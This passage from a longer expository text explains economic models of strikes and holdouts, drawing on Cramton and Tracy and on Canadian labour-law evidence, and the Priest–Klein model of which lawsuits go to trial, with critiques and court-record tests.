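The average American strike in Cramton and Tracy's records lasted 43 days, which at her estimated rate would lower the wage by 1.3 percent. Wages differ between contracts for many other reasons, so a researcher could easily miss an effect this small. Imprecision alone is a less convincing explanation of Card's result, though, because Canadian strikes lasted two weeks longer on average, which should have made a relationship between strike length and wages easier to detect.

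The two results could also differ because of who held the private information. Cramton and Tracy point out that the concession curve can slope upward when the firm is unsure about the union, because a union whose members can cope well with a strike holds out longer and wins more. If some strikes in a sample reveal the firm's finances and others reveal the union's endurance, the two slopes may cancel out. This explanation remains a conjecture, since no evidence shows that the Canadian sample contained more strikes that revealed the union's endurance.

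Card, McConnell and two other researchers made a simpler comparison, between contracts signed after a strike and contracts signed without one. They tended to find higher wages after strikes, although the difference was rarely significant and sometimes changed sign. This seems at first to contradict the theory, because one might expect lower wages after strikes if poorer firms are the ones that endure them.

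But the comparison mixes two effects. Poorer firms should be more likely to have strikes, yet a union also has more reason to strike where a strike would raise the wage substantially. In Cramton and Tracy's fitted model, wages rise by 7.2 percent after a strike and 5.3 percent after an immediate agreement, even though the agreed wage falls the longer a strike lasts. Wages rise least, by 4.4 percent, when the union puts pressure on the firm without stopping work.

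### Holdouts

During a holdout, American labour law generally requires the firm to keep paying the wage in the expired contract until bargaining reaches an impasse. Workers can still impose costs on the firm by "working to rule", doing exactly what the contract requires and no more. Cramton and Tracy describe how pilots at American Airlines called in sick at busy times, lowered the landing gear early to waste fuel and refused to make visual landings. The firm may also lose business because customers fear a strike. In 1990 some UPS customers switched to other carriers before its labour contract expired.

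Holdouts were nearly five times as common as strikes in the American negotiations that Cramton and Tracy studied. They counted a negotiation as a holdout if there was no strike and the new contract was signed more than one day after the old one expired. The median holdout lasted 32 days and the median strike 27. Half of the strikes began within two days of expiry, but some unions held out for weeks before striking.

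The table shows why strike counts alone can mislead.

| Period | Holdouts | Strikes | All disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–79 | 39% | 13% | 52% |
| 1980–89 | 53% | 9% | 62% |
| 1989 alone | 65% | 4% | 69% |

Strikes became less common in the 1980s, but disputes as a whole became more common, so counting only strikes would make bargaining look more harmonious than before. Changes in the overall dispute rate account for at most 14 percent of the variation in the strike rate across the sample years. Most of the variation comes from unions switching between strikes and holdouts.

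Holdouts are milder than strikes, so counting the two equally would also be wrong. In Cramton and Tracy's fitted model, the loss is 4 percent of the workforce's value during a holdout and 25 percent during a strike. At the average durations in their data, 63 days for holdouts and 43 for strikes, holdouts would have destroyed about as much value in total as strikes did. This comparison is rough because they chose the 4 percent to make the model fit, and nobody measured it.

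### Why a union strikes or holds out

In the model, the union's expected payoff from either weapon is what workers earn while using it plus a share of the value it destroys. A strike destroys more and so wins a higher wage, but the workers give up their old pay in the meantime. The union strikes if the old wage is below

s + (d₁ − d₂) × m × p,

where *s* is what strikers can earn elsewhere, and *d₁* and *d₂* are the fractions of value that a strike and a holdout destroy. The cutoff *m* is the lowest value at which a firm accepts the opening demand, and *p* is the chance that the firm is above it. In the fitted model this gives 0.35 + 0.21 × 1.00 × 0.48, or about 0.45. Old wages range from 0.43 to 0.53, so roughly a fifth of unions prefer to strike.

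When inflation erodes the old wage, unions should therefore be more likely to strike instead of holding out. Low unemployment should also make strikes more likely, since strikers can more easily find temporary work. Strike pay and public benefits for strikers should too, especially if the firm has to fund them, because the strike then costs the firm more. If the firm can easily replace strikers, the union has more reason to keep its members at work.

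Cramton and Tracy tested these predictions on 659 disputes. When real wage growth under the old contract was one standard deviation higher (about 7 percentage points), the share of disputes that became strikes was 3 points lower. Before 1982, it was 7 points lower. The model predicts the direction correctly but implies a drop of about 35 points. Cramton and Tracy had assumed that old wages vary little between firms, which makes the predicted choice of whether to strike very sensitive to those wages.

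The results on local labour markets were weaker. Before 1982, strikes made up a larger share of disputes when national unemployment was low and when employment in the industry was above trend. But unions in states with faster employment growth were less likely to choose a strike, contrary to the prediction. After 1981 the effect of real wages reversed. Unions whose members had lost ground to inflation now seemed less likely to strike, although this estimate is only marginally significant. Cramton and Tracy suggest that falling real wages had become a sign that a company wanted concessions and was willing to replace strikers permanently, but they had no data on replacements to check this.

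In the model, firms could avoid strikes by raising pay during the holdout if the union drew no conclusion from the raise. But if the union took it as a sign of wealth, no firm would offer one, because the union would then demand more in the final contract.

The union's choice between a strike and a holdout also complicates the evidence on uncertainty. Strikes cost more when uncertainty is greater, because firms take longer to reveal what they can pay. A very uncertain union may therefore prefer the cheaper holdout. In the fitted model, greater uncertainty slightly increases disputes overall but slightly reduces strikes. Tracy's finding of more strikes at firms with volatile share prices supports the private-information theory in general, but doesn't match what this version predicts.

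### When the cost of a strike changes

The models so far assume that each day of a strike costs the same. A manufacturer may lose little while it can sell from stock, then lose customers when the stock runs out. Or a strike may hurt most at the start, before the firm has trained replacements. In *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats*, Cramton and Tracy (1994) let the cost of a strike change over time in their signalling model.

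They first show that the later phase largely determines the wage, even when the strike ends before reaching it. The parties settle at a weighted average of the wages each phase alone would produce, where a phase's weight is the share of the remaining contract it would occupy if the parties never agreed. For a three-year contract in which costs change after 30 days and the interest rate is 10 percent, the later phase has a weight of 97 percent at the outset. Workers may therefore win a good wage even if their strike barely affects production in its first week, because both sides know what would happen in its second month.

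The table gives results for strikes whose cost changes after 30 days. Costs are percentages of the workforce's value to the firm, and wage declines are per 100 days of strike.

| Cost before day 30 | Cost after day 30 | Average length | Early wage decline | Later wage decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 32 days | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 61 days | −0.1% | 5.1% |
| 5% | 25% | 42 days | 0.5% | 3.1% |
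| 25% | 5% | 7 days | 4.6% | none left |

Strikes last longer when their costs rise later on, the opposite of what the joint-cost theory predicts. Higher future costs widen the gap between the wages that rich and poor firms will pay, so a firm has more to gain from proving it is poor. Because waiting still costs the firm little in the early phase, it must wait longer to prove this.

Rising costs can also flatten the concession curve or make it slope upward for a time. As the expensive phase of a strike gets closer, it has more influence on the wage and raises it, which can offset the decline that comes from poorer firms settling later. A rich firm still has no reason to change when it settles, because a firm that waits pays the slightly higher wage for a shorter time.

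The second row of the table resembles Card's result, with almost no slope among short strikes and a decline among long ones. Cramton and Tracy also surveyed firms and unions involved in major American strikes of the 1980s, and most said their costs would have increased if the strike had continued. Rising costs are therefore a plausible explanation, but they also make the concession curve a much weaker test of private information, because a flat or rising curve no longer contradicts the theory. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to measure how costs changed during each strike and predict the slope from those costs before looking at wages.

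Unemployment benefits provide some evidence that future payoffs affect current bargaining. In New York, strikers could claim benefits after eight weeks, and Kennan found that strikes there settled at a higher rate during those first eight weeks. In the model, benefits that begin after 60 days lower the later settlement rate from 21.8 to 12.4 percent a week if the state pays for them. If the firm pays for them in full through its taxes, the settlement rate doesn't change and wages rise. During a 1971 strike, New York Telephone paid $40 million of the $49 million in benefits that its strikers received.

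### What Canadian labour laws changed

Canadian provinces set most of their own labour law, so researchers can compare provinces that have different rules, and compare a single province before and after its rules change. Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy (1999) made these comparisons in *The Effect of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strikes and Wages*, using private-sector contracts from January 1967 to March 1993 that each covered at least 500 workers. Strikes occurred in 16 percent of the negotiations.

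| Rule | Prediction for strikes | Estimated change in the chance of a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage conciliation plus two weeks' cooling off | Fewer | −4.8 points, imprecise |
| Compulsory strike vote | Little effect | More than −7 points |
| Right to reopen the contract early | Fewer | −6 points, significant |
| Right to reopen after technological change | Fewer | +4 to +5 points |
| Compulsory union dues | More | No clear effect |
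| Ban on replacement workers | More | +12 points, just short of significance at the 10% level |

Conciliation is the measure most directly related to information. A government officer had to meet the parties before a strike could begin, and some provinces then required a board to publish recommendations. If this process helped unions learn what firms could pay, it should have reduced the number of strikes. The estimates suggest that it did, and the effect was more than twice as large when a board followed the officer, but both estimates are imprecise. Cramton and colleagues conclude that conciliation did little to reduce the cost of strikes. This is weak evidence against the private-information explanation of strikes, because conciliators may have been unable to verify firms' profits.

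A cooling-off period delays a strike after conciliation ends. In the model, it works like a compulsory holdout. Some disputes settle before the strike can begin, but the union's bargaining position hardly changes because both sides know a strike is coming. Cramton and colleagues estimated a small and insignificant reduction in strikes. The theory also predicts shorter strikes after a delay, because the firm has already revealed some information by waiting. But Gunderson and Melino found that each day of compulsory delay from conciliation and cooling off was associated with an extra half day of strike. Cramton and Tracy reconcile this with their model by assuming that some unions are more uncertain than others. The easier disputes then settle during the delay, and the strikes that remain are the ones that would have lasted longest anyway.

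The effect of compulsory strike votes suggests that private information does not fully explain strikes. If a vote prevents strikes, some union leaders must have been calling them without majority support. This fits Ashenfelter and Johnson's emphasis on the difference between leaders and members better than a model that treats the union as a single actor.

The right to reopen a contract early appears to have benefited both sides. It lowered the cost of negotiating, possibly because the parties no longer had to settle every contingency in advance, and it did not systematically change wages. However, strikes were more common where unions had the right to reopen after technological change. The model cannot easily explain this, since that right should have helped in the same way.

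Bans on replacement workers had the largest effect on both wages and strikes. Cramton and colleagues estimated that real wages were significantly higher under a ban, at an average cost to employers of C$4.75 million per contract in 1993 dollars. In an earlier version of the study, Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy (1995) concluded that the higher wages more than made up for workers' losses from longer and more frequent strikes. A union may therefore rationally support a law that makes bargaining breakdown more likely. The estimates depend heavily on Quebec, because the other two provinces with bans introduced them only in the last three months of the data. Only 5 percent of the variation in whether a ban applied was independent of the other factors in the analysis.

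The same study includes a modest test of whether uncertainty leads to strikes. If a union's knowledge of the firm becomes outdated between negotiations, strikes should be more likely after longer contracts. The chance of a strike was 1.8 percentage points higher after a five-year contract than after a three-year one. Strikes were also more common in industries with more variable profitability, but this relation was no longer statistically significant after controlling for differences between industries and years.

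### Strikes when both sides know everything

The evidence on wages and holdouts does not rule out theories in which strikes occur without private information. Raquel Fernandez and Jacob Glazer (1991), and separately Hans Haller and Steinar Holden (1990), studied bargaining in which both sides know all the payoffs and the union repeatedly decides whether to strike or keep working at the old wage. Cramton and Tracy explain that these models have several equilibria because the outcome depends on what the firm expects the union to do later.

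Such expectations can sustain a strike. Suppose a workforce produces 10 a week and the old wage is 4. The firm keeps paying 4 if it expects the union never to strike, but pays 5 if it expects a strike after every refusal. Now suppose both sides expect a strike that uses up 4 percent of the value of a lasting agreement and ends at a wage of 4.5. Both sides then have a reason to hold out, because the firm will pay only 4 if the union gives up early and shows that it never strikes, and the union will insist on 5 if the firm gives in early.

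The union then prefers a strike, worth 0.96 × 4.5 = 4.32 to it, to the old wage of 4. The firm also prefers a strike, which leaves it with 0.96 × 5.5 = 5.28, to giving in and keeping 5. An immediate deal at 4.5 would be better for both, but neither can propose it without appearing weak. Sharing information would not help here. A mediator might, by proposing 4.5 to both at once so that neither has to move first.

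This theory is consistent with Card's flat concession curve, because the final wage depends on expectations and need not fall as the strike goes on. It could also explain why holdouts spread in the 1980s without any obvious change in what unions knew, because employers may have stopped expecting strikes. But the model has equilibria with no strikes, so it allows strikes without predicting when they will happen, and it doesn't explain why uncertainty about profits should matter. Cramton and Tracy avoid multiple equilibria by assuming that the union commits to its best threat at the start. Under that assumption, complete information would eliminate strikes.

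A strike can also be rational because it changes bargaining power in later negotiations. Suppose a union and a firm will bargain over five contracts, each worth 10, and would normally split each one equally. The firm is about to introduce machines that will reduce the union's share to 2 in each of the last four contracts. A strike now would cost each side 2 but preserve the equal split in all five. The union would then get (5 − 2) + 4 × 5 = 23. Without a strike, it would get at most 10 + 4 × 2 = 18, even if the firm gave it the whole value of the first contract.

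Both would do better by splitting all five contracts equally, which would give them 25 each. The firm cannot credibly promise to do this, because it would have no reason to keep the promise once the union is weak. Fearon gave this inability to commit as his other explanation for war between rational states. An enforceable long-term contract might prevent the strike, but opening the firm's books would not.

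This account suits disputes over union recognition, job security or permanent replacements, where the result affects every later contract. Future bargaining power can matter even in a wage dispute, because today's wage is what workers will be paid during the next holdout. Cramton and Tracy use this to explain why firms may offer lump sums instead of raising the basic wage. But a struggle over future power gives no particular reason to expect wages to fall as strikes get longer, so McConnell's result fits private information better.

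A strike to build a reputation for toughness depends on private information about the union, so disclosing the firm's profits would not remove the reason for striking. Longer strikes of this kind should win higher wages, as in the upward-sloping curve that Cramton and Tracy describe. A union that bargains with several employers may even strike against one that already knows how tough it is, to show the others that it is tough. Complete information between those two parties would not be enough to prevent that strike.

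## The Priest–Klein model of which lawsuits reach trial

Unlike a strike, which ends when the parties agree, a trial ends when a judge or jury decides, so each side has to forecast that decision beforehand. If their forecasts are far enough apart, no settlement will suit both of them, even if neither is hiding anything.

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, modeled which disputes reach trial. The model matters to researchers who use court records, because they can see who won at trial but usually know little about the cases that settled. The parties choose which cases to settle, so the disputes that reach trial differ from disputes in general. This difference is called the selection effect.

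### From the facts of a case to a trial

Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018), in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, explain the idea with a traffic accident. The driver is liable if she was going faster than the speed limit of 30 miles per hour. Her true speed represents the quality of the plaintiff's case, and the speed limit represents the standard the court applies. In the model, the court finds out the true speed, which determines the result of the trial. But while they bargain, the parties don't know the true speed, and each has to estimate it from memory, witnesses and physical evidence.

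Let *y* be the true quality of the case and *y\** the standard. The plaintiff's estimate, *yₚ*, is *y* plus a random error, and the defendant's is *y* plus another. The two errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation σ that both sides know. The plaintiff then puts the chance of winning at

Pₚ = Φ((yₚ − y\*) / σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Suppose σ is 5 mph. A plaintiff who estimates the speed at 35 is one standard deviation above the limit and expects to win with a probability of 84 percent. A defendant who estimates it at 25 puts the plaintiff's chance, P_d, at 16 percent.

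For the decision to go to trial, Priest and Klein used a formula that William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould had developed in the early 1970s. Let *J* be the judgment if the plaintiff wins, *C* the two sides' combined cost of a trial, and *S* their combined cost of settling. They go to trial when

Pₚ − P_d > (C − S) / J.

The right-hand side is what the parties save by settling, as a fraction of the judgment. With a judgment of 100, trial costs of 40 and settlement costs of 10, the threshold is 0.3. The table assumes that the parties split both costs equally.

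| Plaintiff's forecast | Defendant's forecast | Gap | Least the plaintiff accepts | Most the defendant pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 55 | 65 | Settlement |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 60 | 55 | Trial |

In the first row, the plaintiff expects to win 70 at trial and pay 20 in costs, which leaves 50. Settling costs her 5, so she needs at least 55. The defendant expects to lose 50 at trial and pay 20 in costs, a total of 70. Settling also costs him 5, so he will offer at most 65.

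Only optimism leads to trial in this model. If the defendant rates the plaintiff's chances of winning higher than the plaintiff does, the gap between their estimates is negative and they settle easily.

The formula assumes that the parties always settle when some amount would suit both. Lee and Klerman (2016) point out in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* that a gap above the threshold is enough to cause a trial, but that parties with a smaller gap might still fail to settle because each holds out for better terms. Priest and Klein left out that possibility.

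### Why close cases go to trial

In each row of the next table, the plaintiff overestimates the driver's speed by 5 mph and the defendant underestimates it by 5 mph. Their estimates are always 10 mph apart, but the gap matters only when the true speed is near the limit.

| True speed | Plaintiff's forecast | Defendant's forecast | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 | Settlement |
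| 30 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.68 | Trial |
| 35 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 | Trial |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 | Settlement |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Settlement |

If the driver was going 50, both parties expect the plaintiff to win, even if one thinks she was going 45 and the other 55, so they settle for close to the full judgment. If she was going 20, both expect the plaintiff to lose, and they settle for little. An ordinary measurement error can change a side's view of who will win only if her speed was near 30.

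Most close cases still settle. When the true speed is exactly 30, each side's forecast is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the plaintiff's exceeds the defendant's by more than 0.3 only 24.5 percent of the time. In the rest, the forecasts are close or the defendant rates the plaintiff's chances higher than the plaintiff does.

The next table gives the chance of a trial at different speeds, with the original errors and with errors half as large.

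| True speed | Trial rate, σ = 5 mph | Trial rate, σ = 2.5 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| 25 or 35 | 17% | 5% |
| 20 or 40 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 15 or 45 | 0.6% | practically none |

Better estimates reduce trials because fewer cases count as close. A speed of 35, for example, is one standard deviation from the limit with the larger errors and two with the smaller ones. Better estimates don't help the parties settle a case that lies exactly on the standard.

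### The 50 percent prediction

Trial rates in the table are the same above and below the limit. For example, the parties are as likely to go to trial over a speed of 33, where the plaintiff wins, as over a speed of 27, where the defendant wins. If disputes were equally common on both sides of the limit, plaintiffs would therefore win half of all trials.

Disputes need not be so evenly balanced. Suppose the true speeds in all disputes follow a bell curve centred on 25 with a standard deviation of 5. If every dispute went to trial, plaintiffs would win only 16 percent of them. The table gives approximate results when the parties settle according to the formula.

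| Size of errors (σ) | Disputes that go to trial | Trials won by plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 15% | 22% |
| 2.5 mph | 8% | 31% |
| 1 mph | 3% | 41% |
| 0.1 mph | 0.3% | 49% |

As the errors shrink, trials come from an ever narrower band around the limit of 30. Within a narrow band, disputes just above the limit are about as common as those just below it, whatever the distribution is elsewhere, so the win rate approaches 50 percent.

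Priest and Klein argued for this result with graphs and simulations. Lee and Klerman published the first full proof that kept to the original model. They measured each case's distance from the standard in units of the parties' error, *z* = (*y* − *y\**)/σ. The chance of a trial, which they call Π, then depends only on *z*. If *g* describes how common cases of each quality are, the plaintiff's win rate at trial is

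∫₀^∞ Π(z) g(y\* + σz) dz / ∫₋∞^∞ Π(z) g(y\* + σz) dz.

As σ approaches zero, *g*(*y\** + σ*z*) approaches *g*(*y\**) for every *z*. This constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, leaving the share of the area under Π where *z* is above zero. That share is one half because Π is symmetric. The hard part was proving that the total area under Π is finite, which the cancellation requires.

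The proof concerns a limit that no real court can reach, because if the two sides made no errors, both would know who would win and no dispute would go to trial. In the example, plaintiffs still win only 41 percent of trials when just 3 percent of disputes are tried.

Priest and Klein believed real litigation was close to the limit because only about 1 percent of American cases went to trial, and they assumed the other 99 percent settled. But judges decide many cases on motions before trial, as Klerman and Lee explain in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. A better estimate of the American settlement rate is about two-thirds. Klerman and Lee conclude that results about the limit are probably irrelevant in practice.

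They also criticise Priest and Klein for basing their one-third threshold on the share of any winnings that a plaintiff's lawyer usually takes. Under a simple arrangement of this kind, the lawyer takes a third whether the case settles or not, so the fee doesn't measure what a settlement saves. The fee also leaves out the defendant's costs.

### Unequal stakes

So far the defendant has lost exactly what the plaintiff won. A manufacturer that loses a product liability case may also lose customers, or face other plaintiffs who rely on the judgment. Suppose losing would cost the defendant 200 in total while the plaintiff would still receive 100. With the same legal costs as before, they go to trial when

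100 Pₚ − 200 P_d > 30.

The parties with forecasts of 0.75 and 0.40, who went to trial before, now settle, because the plaintiff would still accept 60 and the defendant will now pay as much as 95. Even if the plaintiff is certain of winning, the case goes to trial only if the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance below 35 percent. Manufacturers therefore settle the cases that look dangerous and take the safer ones to trial, so plaintiffs win less than half of the trials.

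When the plaintiff has more at stake, the reverse happens. A patent holder may be in this position, because losing the patent would also end its claims against other firms. Lee and Klerman found that a large enough difference in stakes leads to trials even when the two sides agree about who will win. Suppose winning is worth 200 to the plaintiff, losing costs the defendant 100, and both are sure the plaintiff will win. The plaintiff wants at least 185 to settle, but the defendant will pay no more than 115. As the parties' errors shrink, the only trials left are ones that plaintiffs are certain to win, so their win rate approaches 100 percent.

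This makes the 50 percent prediction hard to refute. A researcher who finds that plaintiffs win 30 percent of trials can always suggest that defendants had more at stake, unless there is separate evidence about the stakes.

### Six claims under one name

Scholars have used "the Priest–Klein hypothesis" for several different claims. Lee and Klerman separated six of them.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
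| Cases that go to trial are not a random sample of disputes | True |
| With equal stakes, the plaintiff's win rate approaches 50% as errors shrink | True |
| With equal stakes, the win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute were tried | True for small errors, otherwise only sometimes |
| As errors shrink, the side with more at stake comes to win more than half of trials | True |
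| As errors shrink, the distribution of disputes stops affecting the win rate | True |
| Win rates at trial reveal nothing about the law or the courts | False |

They proved the claims marked true for any distribution of disputes that is continuous, bounded and nowhere zero. The results about shrinking errors hold whether or not the parties know this distribution and allow for it in their forecasts.

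The third claim would matter most for real courts because it does not require tiny errors. Lee and Klerman proved it for errors of any size, but only under further conditions, which a bell curve satisfies but many other distributions do not. Their proof also assumes that the parties don't use the distribution in their forecasts.

The two had already disproved the last claim, that win rates reveal nothing, in 2014. Suppose the speed limit in the example falls from 30 to 25 mph, the average speed in the disputes. If the parties' prediction errors are 5 mph, the plaintiff's win rate at trial rises from 22 to 50 percent, which is enough to show that the law has changed. If the errors are 0.1 mph, it rises only from 49 to 50 percent, so Priest and Klein's claim would be roughly right if the parties could predict trials almost perfectly.

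Win rates are still not a reliable measure of legal change. In later work, Lee and Klerman found that when errors are small and the parties know the distribution of disputes, a change in the law that favours plaintiffs can lower their win rate at trial. In *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, Gelbach (2016) argues that Lee and Klerman are too optimistic about using such data, because the conditions they need are hard to check and assuming them is little different from assuming that selection is not a problem.

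### When the defendant knows more

Private information leads to a different set of trials. *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (Bebchuk 1984) models a defendant who knows how likely a court is to find him liable and a plaintiff who knows only the range of possibilities and makes a single demand. This is screening, as in the earlier example of a union that did not know what the firm could pay.

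If the judgment and costs are the same as before, and the plaintiff's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 80 percent, every defendant would pay 55 to avoid a trial. The plaintiff does better by demanding 65, which defendants accept if the plaintiff's chance is above 50 percent. At that demand, 75 percent of defendants settle and 25 percent go to trial. Demanding 66 would bring in 1 more from each defendant who settles, but it would send another 2.5 percent of defendants to trial, where the plaintiff would get 30 less than by settling. The gain and the loss are both 0.75, so 65 is the best demand.

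The defendants who go to trial are the ones most likely to win. Plaintiffs win 45 percent of these trials, but would win 60 percent if every case were tried. If the plaintiff has the private information and the defendant makes the offer, the plaintiffs with the strongest cases refuse it, so plaintiffs win more often at trial than they would if every case were tried. Klerman and Lee cite work by Keith Hylton showing that the better-informed side generally wins more often.

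Under Priest and Klein's formula, none of these cases would go to trial. The plaintiff's forecast before bargaining is 60 percent and the defendants who refuse have forecasts between 40 and 50 percent, so the gap is at most 20 percentage points. In every case, there is a settlement that both sides would prefer to trial, but the plaintiff risks losing it to get more from the defendants with weak defences.

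Less private information can end these trials. If the plaintiff knew that her chance of winning was between 50 and 80 percent, she would still demand 65, and every defendant would accept. With these costs, no cases go to trial when the range is 30 percentage points or less. Beyond that, more cases go to trial as the range widens.

### When the informed side makes the offer

Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *Settlement, Litigation, and the Allocation of Litigation Costs*, reversed the roles. The plaintiff knows her true damages and makes a demand, and the defendant decides whether to accept it. A plaintiff with greater damages demands more. If the defendant accepted every demand, plaintiffs with minor injuries would demand as much as those with serious ones, so he refuses higher demands more often. A badly injured plaintiff is more willing to risk refusal than one with a minor injury because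 she would win a larger award at trial.

Klerman and Lee later adapted this model to cases that differ in the plaintiff's chance of winning. Gelbach gives their formula for the version in which the defendant has the private information and makes the offer. When the plaintiff's chance is *q* and the highest possible chance is *h*, the probability of a trial is

1 − exp(−(h − q) / K),

where *K* is the threshold in Priest and Klein's formula, here 0.3. (Gelbach sets *h* at 1.) The next table applies this to the same range of cases, from 40 to 80 percent.

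| Plaintiff's chance of winning | Trial rate if the plaintiff makes the offer | Trial rate if the defendant makes the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 74% |
| 60% | 0% | 49% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% |
| All cases | 25% | 45% |

Plaintiffs win 55 percent of trials when the informed defendant makes the offer and 45 percent when the plaintiff does. Both figures are below the 60 percent they would win if every case were tried. In these two models, the cases most likely to go to trial are the ones that most favour the informed side, whereas in Priest and Klein's model they are the close ones.

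Daughety and Reinganum (2014), in *Settlement and Trial*, explain that whether a party would want to keep its information secret also depends on who makes the offer. Private information helps the party that has it when the uninformed side makes the offer. The defendant with the weakest case settles for 65, though he would have paid 95 if the plaintiff had known the facts. But private information hurts the informed party when it makes the offer itself, because the other side is suspicious and often refuses a fair proposal. A defendant making such an offer would like to prove how strong his case is but may have no cheap way to do so.

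### Any win rate is possible

Shavell (1996), in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, used a screening model to challenge the idea that win rates tend towards 50 percent. In the version that Gelbach works through, a case is one of two kinds, one stronger for the plaintiff than the other, and the defendant knows which it is. If the plaintiff demands the most that a defendant facing the stronger kind would pay, only the weaker cases go to trial. The plaintiff win rate at trial is then the rate for the weaker cases, which could be 20 percent or 60 percent.

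Shavell also showed that the share of trials plaintiffs win does not determine the share of settled cases they would have won, which can be any other figure.

The 50 percent result can fail even when neither side knows much more than the other. Gelbach shows that any win rate is possible when both sides' forecasts follow the same distribution and are almost perfectly accurate, and Priest and Klein's own formula determines which cases go to trial. The result therefore depends on more than accurate forecasts. It also depends on Priest and Klein's assumption that each side forms its forecast by estimating where the facts fall relative to a sharp legal line.

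Klerman and colleagues tested how much of the result still holds when bargaining is modelled explicitly. In their model, each side has its own estimate of the facts and draws sensible conclusions from what it knows about disputes in general. In most of the outcomes they analyse, close cases are still the most likely to go to trial. But if one side makes a single final offer, that side wins more than half the trials. A plaintiff who makes the offer settles nearly all the cases she would probably lose, and also those she is almost sure to win, so the trials come from cases she is somewhat more likely to win than lose. When both sides name a figure at the same time and bargain equally hard, the win rate can be 50 percent, depending on costs and other assumptions.

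All these models predict a selection effect, but only a few predict that plaintiffs win 50 percent of trials. The models also differ on whether close or one-sided cases reach trial, which researchers can in principle check against court records.

### Sharing a secret and correcting optimism

If trials result from private information, the obvious remedy is to make the informed side share it. American lawsuits have a stage for this, called discovery, when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. Daughety and Reinganum describe a model by Joel Sobel in which the defendant must reveal his evidence if the plaintiff rejects his first offer. In that model, discovery always makes a trial less likely. It also helps the plaintiff and hurts the defendant, so defendants have reason to resist it even though it reduces total legal costs. If both sides had to disclose everything before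 they bargained, they would always settle.

If optimism keeps the parties from settling, disclosure may achieve nothing, as when the two sides in wage talks have different forecasts. A neutral opinion that both sides trust may help, and so may clearer legal rules, which leave less room to misjudge the outcome.

Priest and Klein's model has two possible readings, so it does not determine which remedy to choose. Lee and Klerman explain that the parties may start with the same beliefs about disputes in general and then receive different private evidence about their own case, or they may start with different beliefs and have no private evidence. The formula and most of the results are the same under both readings.

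The distinction matters for policy because of a theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976. If two people start with the same beliefs, and it is common knowledge between them what each now thinks, they cannot disagree. On the private-evidence reading, a full and honest exchange would therefore end the disagreement and the case would settle, but it is hard to get honest answers from people who gain by exaggerating. On the other reading, each side already knows what the other thinks and is not persuaded.

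Better forecasts prevent trials when they correct optimism, but they can cause a trial when they reach only one side and correct that side's pessimism. Suppose the plaintiff puts her chances of winning at 75 percent and an overly pessimistic defendant puts them at 70 percent, so they settle. If a better lawyer had convinced the defendant that the true figure was 40 percent, the gap between their estimates would have been 35 percentage points and they would have gone to trial.

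The two explanations also predict different effects from making the loser pay both sides' legal costs. If the parties are optimistic, this rule makes trials more likely, because each expects the other to pay. The threshold becomes (C − S)/(J + C), which lowers it from 0.3 to about 0.21 in the example. Parties with forecasts of 0.75 and 0.50, a gap of 0.25, settle when each pays its own costs but go to trial when the loser pays. In Reinganum and Wilde's model, the rule has no effect on how often cases go to trial if both sides agree on the plaintiff's chance of winning and the plaintiff keeps the whole settlement.

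## What court records show about trial rates and plaintiff wins

Researchers have used court records to test two claims from Priest and Klein's article. The first, known as the selection effect, is that disputes that reach trial differ from those that settle. The second is that plaintiffs win about half of trials when both sides forecast well and have equal stakes. In a 2025 review, Klerman and Lee conclude that the best evidence supports the selection effect, and that the evidence for the 50 percent prediction is weak and partly negative. Few studies of court records address the separate question of whether better information would make trials rarer.

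### Tried cases and settled cases

Testing the selection effect directly requires knowing how strong the settled cases were, which courts rarely record. In 2007, David Studdert and Michelle Mello asked experts to read the claim files in medical malpractice cases and judge whether a medical error had occurred. Trials ended 10 percent of the claims that involved an error and 23 percent of those that did not.

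Klerman and Lee point out that the low win rate of malpractice plaintiffs fits two explanations. A screening model predicts it if doctors know more than patients about what went wrong, because doctors who know they made a mistake will pay to avoid a trial. Unequal stakes also predict it, since a doctor who loses in court may lose patients as well.

Klerman found a comparable test in thirteenth-century England, where private individuals could prosecute crimes and settle with the accused. For a short period, judges took a jury's verdict even when the parties had settled, so the records include verdicts for both settled and unsettled cases. Juries found defendants guilty in 82 percent of one group and 37 percent of the other. Klerman and Lee's review gives the higher figure for the cases that did not settle, but this is probably a slip, because they also write that prosecutors won few of those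 cases. *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?* (Chang and Hubbard, 2018) likewise cites the study as evidence that the defendants, who had more at stake, did better in the cases that did not settle. The gap is far too large to be chance, whichever group had the higher rate.

Leandra Lederman compared settled and tried cases in the US Tax Court and found that the ones with more money at stake were more likely to go to trial.

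### How often plaintiffs win

Nearly all studies that check whether plaintiffs win half of trials find that they don't. Theodore Eisenberg compared win rates across American federal districts and case types with the spread that chance would produce if every trial were a coin toss, and rejected the hypothesis that plaintiffs win half the time. In Japan, Mark Ramseyer and Minoru Nakazato found that plaintiffs won about 80 percent of suits over deaths in car accidents.

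These results are weaker evidence against Priest and Klein's model than they seem, because few researchers can show that the stakes were equal or the forecasts almost perfect. Priest and Klein attribute many of the departures from 50 percent in their Chicago-area data to unequal stakes.

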